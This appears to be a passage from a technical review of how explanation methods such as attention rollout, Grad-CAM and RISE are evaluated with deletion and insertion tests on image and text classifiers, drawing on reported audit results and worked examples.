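Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) examined whether the best method depends on the model's architecture in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. They trained four image models to recognise defect patterns on silicon wafers: ViT-Tiny, a standard vision transformer with a [CLS] position; Swin-Tiny, a transformer that progressively merges patches; and two convolutional networks.

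They chose a method to suit each model's structure, using rollout for ViT-Tiny and Grad-CAM for the other three. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of a late layer by their gradients. Rollout can't run on Swin-Tiny, which has no [CLS] position. They also applied RISE to all four models, hiding random parts of each image 4,000 times. RISE gives a region a high score if the model tends to be confident when that region is visible.

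The table gives deletion scores for one training run of each model, with lower scores better:

| Model and paired method | Paired method | Random order | RISE | Paired method, blurring instead of blacking out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
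| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

Among the paired methods, only rollout clearly beat a random order. Grad-CAM scored 0.492 on the same model, ViT-Tiny, so rollout's advantage was not due to that model being easier to explain. But RISE did best on all four models, so the best method on the wafer images did not depend on the architecture.

It did on a second dataset, MVTec AD, which contains photographs of manufactured objects. There, Grad-CAM had better deletion scores than RISE on the two convolutional networks and Swin-Tiny, while RISE beat rollout on ViT-Tiny. Jia and colleagues conclude that a deletion score describes the combination of model, explanation method and way of removing pixels, rather than the method alone. They trained each model only once on MVTec AD, and the models had already learned from a large collection of ordinary photographs, so several things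 changed at once.

The audit tests rollout but no other composition rule, so it can't compare rollout with flow or addition. It does provide some evidence for combining layers rather than using only the last one. On the wafer images, ViT-Tiny's last-layer attention scored 0.367, compared with 0.211 for rollout through all twelve layers, averaged over three training runs. On MVTec AD, the scores were 0.857 and 0.770.

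### Unfamiliar inputs

A text with 90% of its tokens masked is unlike the texts a classifier was trained on. The classifier's confidence may fall because the input is strange, even if the masked tokens carried little evidence. The choice of replacement can also matter, as the last column of the audit's table shows. When Jia and colleagues blurred pixels instead of blacking them out, rollout on ViT-Tiny went from the best of the four pairs to the second worst. They suggest that blurring a small defect may leave enough of it for the model to recognise, which would penalise a method that had found the right pixels.

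Deleting pixels in random order, with the same replacement, gives a partial check because it shows how fast confidence falls when the choice of pixels carries no information. Another option is to leave the input unchanged and suppress attention to a token. *AtMan* does this and says it avoids the shift in the input distribution, but the resulting attention patterns may also differ from those the later layers were trained with. Mehri and colleagues removed image patches entirely in their SkipPLUS experiments, which is possible with a transformer but not with a convolutional network.

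A more cautious approach is to repeat the test with several replacements and trust only the differences that hold across them. The benchmark of text classifiers reports results for only one kind of masking, so we don't know whether flow's advantage over rollout would hold with others.

### When insertion and deletion disagree

If contributions simply add up, as in the worked network with fixed attention, insertion restores exactly what deletion removes, and both tests prefer the same ranking. They can disagree once inputs interact. Suppose a model's output is 0.6 if a review contains "great" or "amusing" (or both), plus 0.4 if it contains "recommend". The review contains all three words, and two methods both rank "great" first:

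| Ranking | Output after deleting one, two | Output after inserting one, two |
|---|---|---|
| great, amusing, recommend | 1.0, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| great, recommend, amusing | 1.0, 0.6 | 0.6, 1.0 |

The first ranking does better on deletion because it ranks both of the interchangeable words high, so both are removed early. The second does better on insertion because it doesn't rank a word high when adding it would contribute nothing new. Both rankings are reasonable answers to different questions, namely which inputs the prediction can't do without (deletion) and which are enough to produce it (insertion).

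This happened on three of the four models in the MVTec AD experiments:

| Model and paired method | Deletion, paired method | Deletion, RISE | Insertion, paired method | Insertion, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.846 | 0.905 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.909 | 0.927 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.944 | 0.937 |
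| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.855 | 0.792 |

The same method scores best on both tests only for DenseNet121. For ViT-Tiny, RISE scores best on deletion and rollout scores best on insertion, so someone who reported only one test would recommend a method that does worse on the other. Reporting both scores at least reveals this conflict, which averaging them would hide.

### Rules that ignore the predicted class

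Rollout and plain attention flow give the same attribution for every class, but a deletion test measures the probability of one class. In a task with two classes, any word that supports "positive" counts against "negative". If a rule ranks words that support either class highly, masking them can raise the probability as well as lower it. This happens in the signed worked network, where rollout and flow both put C first in the deletion order and removing it raises the output.

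Qiang and colleagues also tested whether methods rank tokens differently for different classes. They left rollout and raw attention out of that test because these methods don't distinguish between classes, but included them in the deletion tests. *AtMan* attributes rollout's tendency to emphasise irrelevant tokens partly to the same limitation.

The test is still fair if the question is why a model chose a particular class, because rollout in its original form can't answer that. But a poor score is weak evidence against multiplying the layers. Chefer and colleagues multiply class-specific maps, and one could compare their product with the flow and the sum of the same maps. Ignoring the class also isn't always a serious handicap. On the wafer images, rollout's deletion score was less than half that of a random order (lower is better).

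### Methods that resemble the test

RISE scores regions by blacking out parts of an image and measuring how the model reacts. This gives it an obvious advantage on the audit's main deletion test, which also blacks out parts of an image. The correlations with ablation in Abnar and Zuidema's 2020 study raise the same concern, because their reference scores come from blanking out tokens. In the extreme case, one could search for the order of removal that makes the probability fall fastest. This order would beat every composition rule on the deletion test without explaining how information travelled through the layers.

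In practice, this advantage does not always lead to better scores. RISE did badly on MVTec AD for three of the four models, even though the test again blacked out pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP both alter or mask parts of the input, yet in the benchmark of text classifiers, LIME scored below integrated gradients on all five tasks and KernelSHAP on four. Both estimate each token's effect from a limited number of altered texts, which may be too few for long reviews.

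More fundamentally, not all the rules are meant to predict the effect of deleting a token. Rollout estimates how much of the top representation came from each token. It could be exactly right and still score badly on a deletion test, because a token can supply much of a representation without affecting the predicted class. Integrated gradients and vector decomposition divide up the output, so a deletion test is closer to what they are meant to measure.

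### Tests with known answers

One alternative is to use inputs whose relevant parts people have marked. Qiang and colleagues used questions about short texts (SQuAD v2) and counted how many tokens of the correct answer appeared among a method's 20 highest-ranked tokens. On BERT, the average was 0.48 for rollout, 1.27 for raw attention and 1.65 for AttCAT. The highest possible average was 3.84, because most answers are short.

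But people mark what is relevant to the task, which may not be what the model used. A model needs the question and the words around an answer as well as the answer itself. In the MVTec AD experiments, rollout on ViT-Tiny overlapped with the true defects more than any other method did on any model, yet it had the worst deletion score of the four paired methods. Either rollout was wrong about which pixels the model relied on, or ViT-Tiny used something other than the defect, and the masks can't be used to distinguish the two.

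Human judgement of whether an attribution looks sensible has the same weakness. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared integrated gradients, rollout and SHAP on a DistilBERT model for film reviews. Integrated gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging", while rollout often emphasised punctuation and the [CLS] token. Kancharla rated integrated gradients as more faithful than rollout, but the criterion was whether the highlighted tokens plausibly influenced the prediction. If a model did rely on punctuation, the correct attribution would look wrong by this criterion.

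A safer test is to build or train a model whose relevant inputs are known. For example, one could add a meaningless marker word to the training texts and make the label depend only on that word. If accuracy falls to chance without the marker, a good attribution should rank the marker first. *MIB* applies the same idea to a small model with a known circuit, but it tests connections between components, not input tokens.

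A marker alone might not distinguish the composition rules, because several of them could identify it. The test would need cases in which the rules' assumptions lead to different answers. The two-dimensional worked network is a very small example. We know that setting A to zero leaves its output unchanged when the attention weights are fixed, so attention flow's score of 0.5 for A is an error, and the deletion test did not detect it.

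A larger model could include the same trap, along with inputs whose contributions cancel and a question whose wording determines what an attention head attends to. The question would expose errors in methods that hold the attention weights fixed. A method's success on such a model would still not show how often trained language models contain the same structures.

Even complete knowledge of a model may not determine every score. In the earlier example of an attention weight multiplied by a value, both factors are necessary, so a deletion test can rule out an attribution that gives either factor a score of zero. But it can't show whether equal shares or a split of 1.4 and 0.4 is right, because each is correct for its own baseline.
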